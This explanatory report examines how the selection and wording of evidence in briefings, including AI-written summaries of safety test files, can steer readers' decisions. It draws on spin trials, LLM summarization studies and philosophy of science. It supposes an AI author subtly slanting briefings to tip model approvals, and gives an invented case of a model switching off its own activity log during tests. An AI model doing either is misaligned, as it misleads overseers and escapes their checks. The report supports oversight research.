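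Persuaders cannot make people believe anything they like, because their account has to fit the data. An account that fits very well makes the data unsurprising, and unsurprising data give people little reason to change their minds much. One free throw can't persuade you that a basketball player is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. Persuaders can change a reader's mind more when the reader's own explanation fits the data badly, as it does when a record looks random. More data may not protect the reader, because a longer record gives persuaders more places to claim that something changed, and a safety file contains many results to interpret.

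Adding a second author with the opposite aim may not protect the reader. In the model, competing persuaders have to offer explanations that fit the data more and more closely, until the data look unsurprising and hardly change the reader's beliefs. The reader may then end up near the original opinion instead of near the truth. A persuader also does better with private messages tailored to each reader than with one message for everybody, which is a reason to give all members of a committee the same briefing.

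An interpretation can help the reader. Schwartzstein and Sunderam, in the paper's *Online Appendix*, divide the effect of persuasion into an information part and a framing part. The first is what the reader would gain by replacing their own interpretation with the true one. The second is the further change from replacing the true interpretation with the persuader's. On average, a reader can't do better than to act on the true interpretation, so the second part is either zero or a loss. This division is possible only in theory, because it requires knowing which interpretation is true.

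Schwartzstein and Sunderam also assume that readers judge interpretations without inventing any of their own. An experienced safety researcher would often think of an alternative to the interpretation in the March update, but an executive with less technical knowledge may depend on the author to supply one. The main results still hold in versions of the model with more sceptical readers, but they are theoretical, so experiments are needed to measure how much wording influences real people.

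### Spin in medical reports

Medical researchers use the word *spin* for reporting that makes a treatment look better than its results show. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014), known as the SPIIN trial, is the earliest randomised trial of spin's effect on readers that a later systematic review found. The researchers collected published cancer trials in which the main outcome was not statistically significant but the abstract's conclusion contained spin, and rewrote each abstract without it. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians, all with experience of running trials, publishing them or reviewing grants, to read an original or a rewritten abstract.

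The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who read abstracts with spin gave ratings 0.71 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), so the effect is probably real but could be very small. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the averages as 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, so both groups thought a benefit was fairly unlikely.

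The clinicians who read the spin also rated the trials less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1) and were more interested in reading the full article (5.1 against 4.3). As a group, they seem to have sensed that something was wrong, yet they still thought better of the treatment. Their interest in the full article is a fair point in defense of evidence-only briefings, since reading it can correct the impression. But the clinicians only stated their interest, and a busy executive who is just as interested may never read the article.

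Patients reacted more strongly. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, recruited 900 members of an online health community, about nine in ten of them patients and most of the others carers. Each read one news story about a drug study, either with its original spin or in a rewritten version, and rated the probability that the treatment would benefit patients:

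| Type of study in the news story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial in patients, not randomised | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These shifts are roughly two to three times as large as the clinicians'. Boutron and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect the clinicians' experience in interpreting research. They also suggest that abstracts contain less spin than news stories and give more of the data, such as the number of patients and the size of the effect. The trials can't separate these explanations. If the difference comes mostly from the data in the abstracts, the format of a briefing might protect decision-makers from spin more than their training does.

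The trials also don't isolate the effect of wording. The ASCO Post's examples of spin in the abstracts include incomplete results for the main outcome, missing safety data and selective reporting of statistically significant secondary outcomes. Under this report's definitions, those are matters of selection. In the news stories, the researchers removed the spin but also added cautions, such as that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for use in patients, so readers of the rewritten stories had information that the other readers lacked. Both results are best read as the combined effect of wording and selection.

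An author can also pass on spin without adding any. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* followed 41 trials from the scientific abstract to the press release and the news. Of the 17 abstracts with spin, 16 led to press releases and news items with the same spin. Only three of the 24 abstracts without spin had press releases that added it. A briefing author who faithfully condenses a development team's own reports may likewise pass on any spin in how the team describes its results, and an AI author might repeat the team's wording or change it again.

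### Accuracy and expertise as protection

Steering, as defined earlier, requires the briefing to be accurate, and it is debatable whether spin qualifies. In the 2019 trials, spin means misrepresentation, whatever the writer's motive. Some spin is inaccurate, such as a claim that a drug caused an improvement when the study had no comparison group. Other spin contains no false statement. For example, an abstract might open with a secondary outcome on which the treatment did well, even though it failed on the main outcome. Neither trial measured how much of the effect came from this second kind of spin, so they are weaker evidence for steering than they first appear.

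A stricter standard of accuracy would forbid misleading impressions as well as false sentences, and most spin would fail it. It would be hard to apply to a safety briefing, because the reviewer would need to know what impression the file ought to leave, and readers of the same file may disagree about that. Checking each sentence against the file is much easier, but the remark about the March update would pass that check.

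Expertise seems to protect against some influences better than others. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts studied how tax professionals judged ambiguous cases. Experienced professionals were affected by the order of the information but not by the client's preference, while inexperienced ones showed the opposite pattern. Perhaps experience teaches people to resist pressure they can recognise, such as a client wanting a particular answer, but the order of facts doesn't feel like pressure. The findings on auditors and McNeil's doctors are similar reasons to be cautious about relying on expert readers.

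Access to the evidence may matter more than the order and wording of the findings. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, found that only two of 35 reports on spin looked at its effect on readers. One of the two compared journal articles on antidepressants for anxiety with reviews of the same trials by the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs. Three of the 16 trials without a positive result had articles with spin, and the agency had judged those three questionable or negative. Its reviewers had reached their own view of the trials, so the comparison doesn't show what they would have thought after reading only the articles. People who approve AI models from a two-page briefing are more like the articles' readers than the agency's reviewers.

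### The size of the effects compared with selection

The spin trials can be roughly compared with the invented file by treating ratings as probabilities, so that 3.6 out of 10 becomes 36%. The comparison is rough because average ratings are not really probabilities. Under this conversion, spin multiplied the clinicians' odds that a treatment works by about 1.4, and the patients' odds by between 2.2 and 2.7. One reassuring finding in the invented file doubles the odds, so spin had a smaller effect than one finding on the clinicians and a slightly larger effect than one finding on the patients.

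Selection can easily have a larger effect than that. If an author replaces one worrying finding with a reassuring one, the odds for a reader with complete selection neglect rise by a factor of 4, and the author can make several such replacements. This figure is calculated for an extreme reader, while the spin trials measured actual people, so the real difference between the effects of selection and wording is smaller. But an author who wanted a particular decision would probably influence it more by choosing the findings than by changing their wording. The effect of order is harder to rank because the belief-adjustment model allows very large effects, but the studies of professionals support the direction it predicts much better than the size.

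Small effects can change a close decision. The full invented file gives odds of 16 to 1, just above the 90% threshold. If unfavourable wording reduced those odds by the factor of 1.4 from the clinicians' trial, the reader would be 92% confident and would still approve. With a factor of 2.2, the smallest of the three from the patients' trials, the reader would be 88% confident and would refuse.

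## What AI-written summaries do to evidence and to readers

An AI can tilt a briefing even when nobody asks it to and it has no stake in the decision. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by Abdulhai and colleagues in which AI tools told only to correct a text's grammar also shifted its meaning. A model has much more room to do this when it summarizes a file.

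### Changes in tone

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) asked six models to summarize Amazon product reviews and news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from its source's in 26.42% of cases, averaged over all the models and both kinds of text.

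They also split each source into thirds and scored how closely the summary matched each third. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was closer to the opening third than to the middle third by more than a set margin. That margin was a rule of thumb. Favouring the opening is also sometimes good editing, for instance when an interview starts with its main news.

Part of the 26% is probably measurement error. When Alessa and colleagues checked 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary were independent, they could produce a false change of tone in up to 15% of cases (1 − 0.92²). The real share is likely lower, because when the model mislabels a review, it will often mislabel the summary in the same way.

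The two newest models in the test, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, changed the tone of 46% and 42% of the interviews, compared with 22 to 26% for the four older models. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives the direction of the changes for those four. They mostly toned down strong opinions. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. In interviews, the models turned negative into neutral in 9 to 13% of cases and neutral into negative in 7 to 9%. They switched between positive and negative in at most 4% of the reviews and under 1% of the interviews.

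Flattening can change a decision. The briefing with six reassuring findings and four worrying ones gives odds of 4 to 1, so a reader who ignores omissions refuses. If the author words two of the worrying findings so blandly that the reader counts them as neutral, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%, and the reader approves.

Other systems have a more consistent slant. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 American hotels with 96,630 customer reviews of those hotels. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the summaries scored 0.94 on average and the reviews 0.71. The gap was widest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. The scoring software counts positive and negative words, so a summary that lists several good points can score close to 1 even if it also mentions the complaints. Still, this pattern would be unwelcome in a safety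 briefing, which most needs to be reliable when results are poor or tests are few.

### Broader claims than the source makes

One reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' paper objected that it had no human summarizers for comparison, so nobody could tell whether the models were worse than people. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, did make that comparison, for a different kind of change. They examined 4,900 summaries by ten models and looked for three ways in which a summary can claim more than its source:

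- It drops the limits on who or what the result covers, so that a finding about the patients in a trial becomes a finding about patients.
- It moves a result from the past tense to the present, so that "did not increase" becomes "does not increase".
- It turns a description into advice.

One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for them. The summary omitted the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added the word "safe".

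Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained at least one broad claim of this kind. The summaries contained many more, and for three of the four models below, an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies made things worse:

| Author of the text | Texts with a broad claim, plain request | Texts with a broad claim, request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
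| DeepSeek | 46 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

Summaries by the three Claude models in the study did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how broad their claims were. To compare models with people, Peters and Chin-Yee used expert-written summaries of 100 medical articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts did not broaden the claims significantly. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). That comparison included GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek but no Claude model. The experts were also writing for other experts, and a press office might have broadened the claims more than they did.

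Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, and some surely were. A change of tense may not matter much to a doctor, but it could matter more in a safety briefing. "The safeguards held in 97 of 100 attacks during a two-week test" describes one test, while "the safeguards resist attacks" also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. A reviewer who checked the second sentence against the file might well approve it.

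Turning description into advice is directly relevant to evidence-only briefings, because a model could add a recommendation that nobody requested. This was the rarest of the three changes. With the plain request, the four older models did this in 1.5 to 3% of 200 abstracts, and they turned advice into description slightly more often.

### Newer models and what they leave out

Models have improved much since those tests, and outright distortion is probably less of a problem. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares models' answers about papers on microbes and cancer with experts' answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers, but they left out information that the experts had included, and slightly more of it than two smaller models did. These omissions matter for a briefing because most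 of the work in turning a long file into two pages is deciding what to include.

The models also tended to leave out the same things, which weakens the safeguard of having a second AI check the first one's briefing. If both models would leave out a finding as too minor, the second won't report it as missing.

Some AI-written summaries also contain errors. For *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), researchers gave the text of their own unpublished paper to models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi) and asked for an abstract. They checked each claim against the paper and catalogued the models' mistakes.

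The material in the file can add its own slant. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an open OpenAI model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than discussion sections. An AI that works from abstracts will therefore repeat some of that overconfidence, much as press releases repeat spin from the abstracts of medical trials. A safety file also contains documents that open with summaries, and an AI author that favours the openings of texts would draw heavily on those summaries.

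### What happens to the readers

Alessa and colleagues tested whether a change of tone affects decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the original reviews. This is a gap of 32 percentage points, though the university and the paper both describe it as "32% more likely". The summaries also raised the price people were willing to pay by 4.5%.

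The researchers measured this effect on examples they chose for their extreme changes, in which the model had made a neutral or negative review positive, so it is not the effect of a typical AI summary. Among the four models with a published breakdown, only about 4% of the product-review summaries changed in that direction. If the other summaries had no effect, a 32-point jump in 4% of cases would raise purchases by about 1.3 points overall. Changes from positive to neutral were more common, so the average effect could be negative.

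The summaries in the experiment also misrepresented their sources, so they do not meet the definition of steering, which requires accuracy. But the experiment does show that readers did not correct for the change. They could not, because they saw only the summary, as would a decision-maker who never opens the file.

A field experiment with real purchases comes closer to testing steering by selection. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly assigned 152,634 shoppers on an Asian car-sales website, where the average price was about $62,000, to see no review summary, a summary of strengths and weaknesses, or a summary of strengths only. Some summaries were labeled as written by an AI or a human editor.

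When the summaries had no label, 2.51% of shoppers who saw the balanced summary asked for an appointment with a dealer, compared with 2.70% of those who saw only strengths. Purchase rates were 0.10% and 0.12%, respectively, too close to tell apart. Leaving out the weaknesses thus made shoppers somewhat more likely to ask for an appointment but had no clear effect on purchases. Perhaps buyers learn about the weaknesses elsewhere before they pay. Safety reviewers could also learn about omitted weaknesses if they have time to question the testers before signing.

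The label had a larger effect than leaving out the weaknesses. When the balanced summary was labeled "AI-generated", appointments rose to 2.97% and purchases fell to 0.05%. Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers imagine an AI has worked systematically through every review, so the strengths and weaknesses it lists both seem well founded. They did not test that explanation directly, and few people in any group bought a car. If the explanation is right, an AI byline could make selection neglect worse, because readers would assume that a finding missing from the briefing was also missing from the file.

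Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the controlled experiments on attitudes, reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary. On the others, a summary at the top or in the middle stressed either benefits or harms.

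The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. The first two columns compare each summary with no summary. The third adds those two distances to give the difference between the summaries, which is what matters for steering.

| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary | Distance between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 | 0.52 |
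| Intended behaviour | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 | 0.30 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 | 0.28 |

A distance of 0.52 means that the typical reader of the benefit summary had a more favourable attitude than roughly 70% of those who read the harm summary. Each summary's effect appears half as large when it is compared with no summary. Experiments that make only this comparison can therefore understate how much the choice of summary matters.

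Placement made less difference. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.10 standard deviations for benefits (not significant on its own) and 0.17 for harms, but had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. This result supports focusing on a briefing's content before its position on the page.

### From shoppers to safety reviewers

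The changes to the text are most likely to carry over to a safety briefing. When a model drops qualifications from medical results or softens complaints about hotels, it does so before anyone reads the summary, and even an expert reader can't restore a qualification that is no longer there. Test reports have more numbers and less opinion than product reviews, so there may be less tone to change and more qualifications to drop.

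The size of the effects on readers is much less likely to carry over. Xu and colleagues found that benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew less about the topic, and clinicians reacted less to spin than patients did. But benefit summaries also had more influence on the attitudes and intentions of people who trusted AI more, and harm summaries had more influence on their intentions and policy support. Staff at an AI company know the subject well and may also trust the tools, so it is hard to guess whether summaries would influence them more or less than the people studied.

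When one AI model writes every briefing, the same habits affect every decision, whereas the habits of several human writers vary and may partly cancel out over many decisions. A small slant in the model's writing would be hard to notice in any single briefing but could still tip close cases, always in the same direction.

None of these studies directly tested whether AI-written briefings steer safety reviewers. A company could run that test at little expense, since it already has the files, the models and the reviewers. Until someone does, the claim that an AI author steers approvals rests on combining two findings from different settings: models alter evidence when they condense it, and people respond to altered evidence.

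### When the reader is also a model

Some readers of briefings are AI models. Anthropic has Claude review its risk assessments, and a company might have one model summarize test reports for another that drafts the final briefing. In experiments, wording affects models too, even though they don't get tired or anxious.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about consequential decisions in health, finance, careers and consumer law. They asked seven models for advice, describing the same probability as either a gain or a loss, such as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain, and the wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases.

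Direct reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%. Almost all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and over 90% of them went in the expected direction, with the loss wording moving the model from uncertain to no or from yes to uncertain. In a release decision, a change from uncertain to no could mean refusing outright instead of ordering another round of tests. Random variation explains little of the effect. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers to the same wording differed 7% of the time, while answers to opposite wordings differed 34% of the time.

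The models varied widely, from 22% for a version of Qwen3 to 63% for GPT-4o-mini. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on eight cognitive biases and found all of them susceptible, but the larger ones less so. The evidence on models that reason before they answer is conflicting. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models and Human Decision Makers* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) cites a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues in which the reasoning models were not sensitive to gain or loss wording. But GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed its answer in 33% of Zhang and colleagues' cases. The tasks differed, since Ge and colleagues asked for risky choices and Zhang and colleagues asked for advice. None of these experiments included a model as recent as GPT-6.2.

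Letting the model read more of the file sometimes makes its choices depend less on wording. Chandramouli and Gernand had six models choose between a safe option and a gamble, such as saving 200 of 600 people for certain or taking a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. With no further information, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the outcomes were worded as losses instead of gains. In some runs, the models could first read up to four of seven cards with details such as costs and side effects. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap shrank from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's grew from 60 to 66. The cards mostly counted against the gamble, so part of the improvement may come from their content rather than the amount of information.

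A simpler remedy worked better in Zhang and colleagues' follow-up. When the prompt stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the share of changed answers fell from 34% to 7%, about the level of random variation. Telling the model to work out both probabilities reduced it only to 23%. Writing "98% passed and 2% failed" therefore protects AI readers from this effect better than telling them to ignore the wording. Zhang and colleagues caution that consistent advice can still be bad advice, and printing both numbers doesn't reveal a test result that the author left out.

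## Whether any selection of evidence is neutral

Steering would be easy to remedy if every file had one neutral briefing. Since the mid-twentieth century, philosophers of science have debated the closely related question of whether a scientist can report evidence without making value judgements (judgements about what is good, bad or worth risking).

In an invented example, test records show a model switching off its own activity log in 3 of 1,000 runs. The testers suspect that this is an artefact of the test and not the model's behaviour, because their software leaves the same record when it crashes. After a day's investigation, they think there is a 30% chance that the model did switch off the log.

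### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that value judgements are part of scientific method itself. His argument has four steps:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. To accept a hypothesis is therefore to judge that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

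Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We need to be much surer that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had insisted on being that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought about the problem that way at all.

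A briefing's author has to make the same kind of judgement about the log. An author who writes "the model switched off its activity log in 3 of 1,000 runs" is treating the failures as real, and one who writes "the test found no genuine failures" is treating them as artefacts. If missing a real failure would be nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the arithmetic used for the approval threshold gives a threshold of 10%, so the author should report the failures as real at a probability of 30%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the author should call the failures artefacts on the same evidence.

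Rudner deliberately set aside the easier argument that scientists also make value judgements when they choose which problem to study, because his opponents could reply that this choice comes before the science begins. Someone writing a briefing can't use that reply, because their main job is choosing which evidence to include.

### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956) gave the classic defence of evidence-only reporting in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, but should report how probable each one is and leave the value judgements to whoever has to act.

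Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that seems, from a tested sample, to be free of active virus. The hypothesis that the batch is safe doesn't specify how the vaccine will be used. The same probability that it is safe might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis on behalf of both can't make the right decision for both. Applying the doctor's stricter standard to everyone would be wrong for the vet.

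Jeffrey's method, applied to the log, produces the sentence "there is a 30% chance that the failures are real". A manager who is considering a public release and accepts a risk of at most 10% holds the model back. A manager deciding only whether 20 engineers may try the model in-house might accept a risk of up to 50% and go ahead. Both can decide without adopting the testers' view of the stakes.

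Jeffrey admitted that his proposal had great difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and even with one it would be hard to carry out. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks list the laws of electromagnetism without giving each a probability. He allowed that these difficulties might defeat his view, but thought Rudner's would fail regardless. Safety testers would face the first two difficulties whenever they had a strange result and no defensible way to put a number on it.

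Jeffrey's argument also relies heavily on users having different stakes, but a safety briefing often serves one decision. He accepted that a scientist could instead judge each case separately. But an author who did so would need a view on how bad each mistake would be, and an evidence-only author is trying to leave that judgment to the reader.

### Judgements that come before the probability

Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that anyone who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered Rudner's argument one of the weightiest objections to his view.

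Jeffrey's answer works better for a private belief than for a written report. A tester can simply be 30% confident, but has to decide when to stop investigating and write the number down. Another week's work might move it to 5% or 80%, and whether that week is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele also defends Rudner's rejoinder by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. Steele's other argument is about the form scientists have to use to communicate their results. If a company's template offers only "confirmed", "unconfirmed" and "no issue", for example, someone has to decide which fits 30%.

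Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found value judgements much earlier, in the choice of method, the description of the data and their interpretation. A mistake at any of these stages can harm someone. Her main example is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists examined the same rat liver slides for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Each time they counted a different number of livers with tumours. The seven experts in 1990 had new standards meant to make classification clearer, but they still settled their disagreements by majority vote. Their count led the state of Maine to relax its dioxin regulation.

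A pathologist judging borderline growths will miss some cancers by calling them all harmless, or raise false alarms by calling them all malignant. As a precaution, studies usually hide from the pathologist which animals received the chemical. This could not fully work here because the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed other signs of poisoning that a pathologist would recognise.

The testers could have changed the log finding in similar ways before anyone estimated a probability. If they had done 100 runs instead of 1,000 and the true failure rate was 0.3%, they would have had a 74% chance of seeing no failures. If they had counted only complete stops in the log, they would have left out any partial interruptions. If they had discarded the three odd runs as faulty, the file would have shown no failures in 997 valid runs. Jeffrey's reader can apply their own stakes to the final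 probability, but would have to go back to the test records to find these choices.

Douglas thinks that values should help decide only which mistake to risk when the evidence leaves the matter open. They cannot replace evidence, so hoping that a model is safe is no reason to believe that the log failures were artefacts.

### Hedging and the space it takes

In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz renewed the defence of value-free reporting with an argument that Elabbar (2023), in *The curatorial view of assessment and the ethics of scientific advice*, calls the hedging defence. Betz argued that scientists have to make debatable judgements only if they must give a plain answer, such as "the failures are real". They can instead give a range, list the possibilities or state their assumptions. Unlike Jeffrey, he did not require a probability for everything. He argued that scientists can keep weakening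 a statement until it is as well established as the fact that coal burns, which leaves no practical risk of error to weigh.

His model was the guidance for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Under this guidance, authors match the type of statement they make to how much is known. They may give a full probability distribution where the evidence supports one, or just report that scientists understand a process poorly.

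A hedged version of the log finding might read: "In 3 of 1,000 runs, records show the model switching off its activity log. A software crash leaves the same record, and the testers could not tell which had happened. The failure rate in this test is between 0% and 0.3%, depending on how many of the three failures are real." People who disagree completely about releasing the model could accept this description. A weaker version, such as "The model may have switched off its log", is even safer but gives a decision-maker almost nothing to act on.

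The hedged version is also longer, with 51 words to the 12 in the plain one, "The model switched off its activity log in 3 of 1,000 runs". In a briefing with room for ten 12-word findings, an author who hedges one this fully has room for only five others, and an author who hedges two has room for only one other. An author who follows Betz's remedy for the judgements inside a finding must therefore leave out more findings.

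The author also has to choose which findings to hedge, which is a kind of framing. If only the worrying results are hedged, readers will discount them and take the reassuring ones at face value. But reassuring results can be artefacts too. The other 997 runs, for example, might look clean because the test was bad at detecting an interrupted log.

Elabbar argues that scientists advising on a large body of research cannot avoid choosing what to include. He compares them to museum curators, who can display only a fraction of a collection. In an IPCC report on reducing emissions, 12 of the 16 chapters exceeded their page limits in the first draft, and some had to be cut by more than half. Scientists working on the report also developed seven ways to present emissions according to who consumes goods instead of where they are made. Each had scientific strengths, but grouping countries by income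 drew attention to the role of rich consumers, and other groupings would have lent support to different policies. Even if every chart had stated its uncertainty perfectly, the scientists would still have had to decide which one to put in the summary.

Most specialists now reject the ideal of value-free science, although the philosopher Matthew Brown notes that the question is not fully settled. The case against neutrality in briefings depends more on their limited space than on Rudner's argument. Betz has a good answer to Rudner for a single finding, if the briefing's author has room to use it.

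### Four standards for choosing findings

An author might still be neutral by following a fixed rule. Here are four plausible ones, applied to the invented file of 12 reassuring and eight worrying findings, with the log failures as one of the eight:

| Standard | Ten findings for the briefing | What the author has to know about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the file | Six reassuring, four worrying | Nothing, once someone has sorted and counted the findings |
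| Equal space for each side | Five reassuring, five worrying | What the sides are |
| Most decision-relevant first | The ten most likely to change the decision | The options and the cost of each mistake |
| What the decision-maker would have picked | Depends on the person | The decision-maker's priorities |

The first two conflict, because a reader who ignores omissions would put the probability of safety at 80% after one briefing and 50% after the other.

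Proportional selection, which looks like the most mechanical method, fixes only the ratio of reassuring to worrying findings. There are 64,680 ways to choose six of the 12 reassuring findings and four of the eight worrying ones, and exactly half of them include the log failures. The ratio also depends on how someone counts the findings. If six of the reassuring findings came from repeats of one test, an author could reasonably count them as one. The file would then have seven reassuring findings and eight worrying ones, and a proportional briefing would contain about five of each.

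Equal space suits a dispute between two parties who both deserve a hearing much better than it suits lopsided evidence. With 19 reassuring findings and one worrying one, the author would have to spend half the briefing on a single result. The rule also allows for only two sides. If the company could release the model to a few customers first, some findings might favour that over both full release and refusal. A speaker at the AAP Conference (2026), a philosophy meeting in Australia, argued that scientific advisers necessarily help determine which actions and outcomes are worth considering.

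Most decision-makers probably want evidence ranked by relevance, which explicitly requires a view about the decision. Someone who worries mainly about models escaping supervision would put the log failures first, even with a 70% chance that they are artefacts, while someone who worries mainly about models helping with cyberattacks might leave them out.

Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, accepts that advisers need values to judge which evidence is relevant, but argues that society should choose those values. He suggests that advisers state the values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and prepare several policy packages for different goals. This is a good solution for a long report, but a two-page briefing would have room for very little evidence on each package.

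The last standard lets the author use the decision-maker's priorities instead of their own, but the author first has to find out what those priorities are. Elabbar describes a decision to include a chart of sea-level rise after 2100 in an IPCC summary for governments. Emissions in the next few decades might commit later generations to five metres of additional rise, but one of the summary's authors was unsure how many policymakers cared about anything beyond 2100. Governments' comments on the summary were a poor guide to what users in general needed, because 89% of the comments came from developed countries.

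Decision-makers may not know which evidence they would have picked, since they haven't read the file. A decision-maker eager to release a model might choose mostly reassuring findings. An author who followed that preference would respect their wishes but leave them badly informed.

### Non-directive genetic counselling

Genetic counselling is a hard case because its practitioners made neutrality a professional ideal. In *Born Imperfect*, West (1993) summarises its aims as establishing a diagnosis, explaining the prognosis and the risk of passing on a disorder, and suggesting ways to prevent or ease it, so that couples can make an informed decision. According to *Shared decision making and non-directiveness in genetic counselling*, clinical geneticists, unlike most other doctors, have a reputation for "non-directive" counselling. Roughly, this means they avoid giving advice or leading people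 towards a decision.

Genetic counsellors have historical reasons to be careful. In *Ethics in genetic counselling*, Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson (2018) recount how attempts to improve the genetic health of populations led to forced sterilisation in several countries and to the murder of patients in Nazi Germany. They conclude that genetic services should always put the interests and wishes of the individuals involved first.

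Clarke (1991), in *Is non-directive genetic counselling possible?*, argued that a professional who offers a prenatal test implies a recommendation to take it. In his view, the offer also tacitly recommends ending the pregnancy if the test finds a disorder, whatever the counsellor personally wants. If he is right, choosing what to mention can favour one decision even when space is unlimited. A counsellor has no two-page limit and can answer every question, but still has to decide whether to mention the test.

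Some evidence suggests that people do not treat every offer as a recommendation. Researchers randomly assigned pregnant women to receive either the usual information about prenatal tests or extra information, given in individual sessions or classes. Nearly all the women accepted ultrasound. Among those who received only the usual information, 79% took a test for cystic fibrosis, but just 34% took up screening for Down's syndrome. Extra information cut the odds of taking the cystic fibrosis test by more than half, which suggests that some women with only the usual information accepted the test because they knew little about it. The trial could not show how much the offers themselves influenced the women's decisions, because every group received them.

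Not telling a patient about a test isn't neutral either, because a patient who never hears of it cannot choose it. *Ethical issues in prenatal genetic diagnosis* (2022), guidance from three British professional bodies (RCP, RCPath and BSGM), includes offering a test and communicating its results among the steps that can raise ethical issues.

Clarke himself later defended a different kind of non-directiveness. He and Wallgren-Pettersson argue that counsellors who only provide information and leave patients to decide come close to abandoning them. They prefer an "active and engaged" approach, in which the counsellor asks "what if" questions and raises possibilities that the patient may have avoided, such as an unclear result or having no test at all. The counsellor influences the patient's thinking considerably, but does so to help them reach their own decision.

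An author could ask someone approving an AI model similar questions, such as "What would you do if the log failures were real?" The comparison is limited because Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson let patients set the criteria for a successful consultation, while a person who approves a model takes risks on behalf of others. The model may be unsafe even if the decision fits that person's values well.

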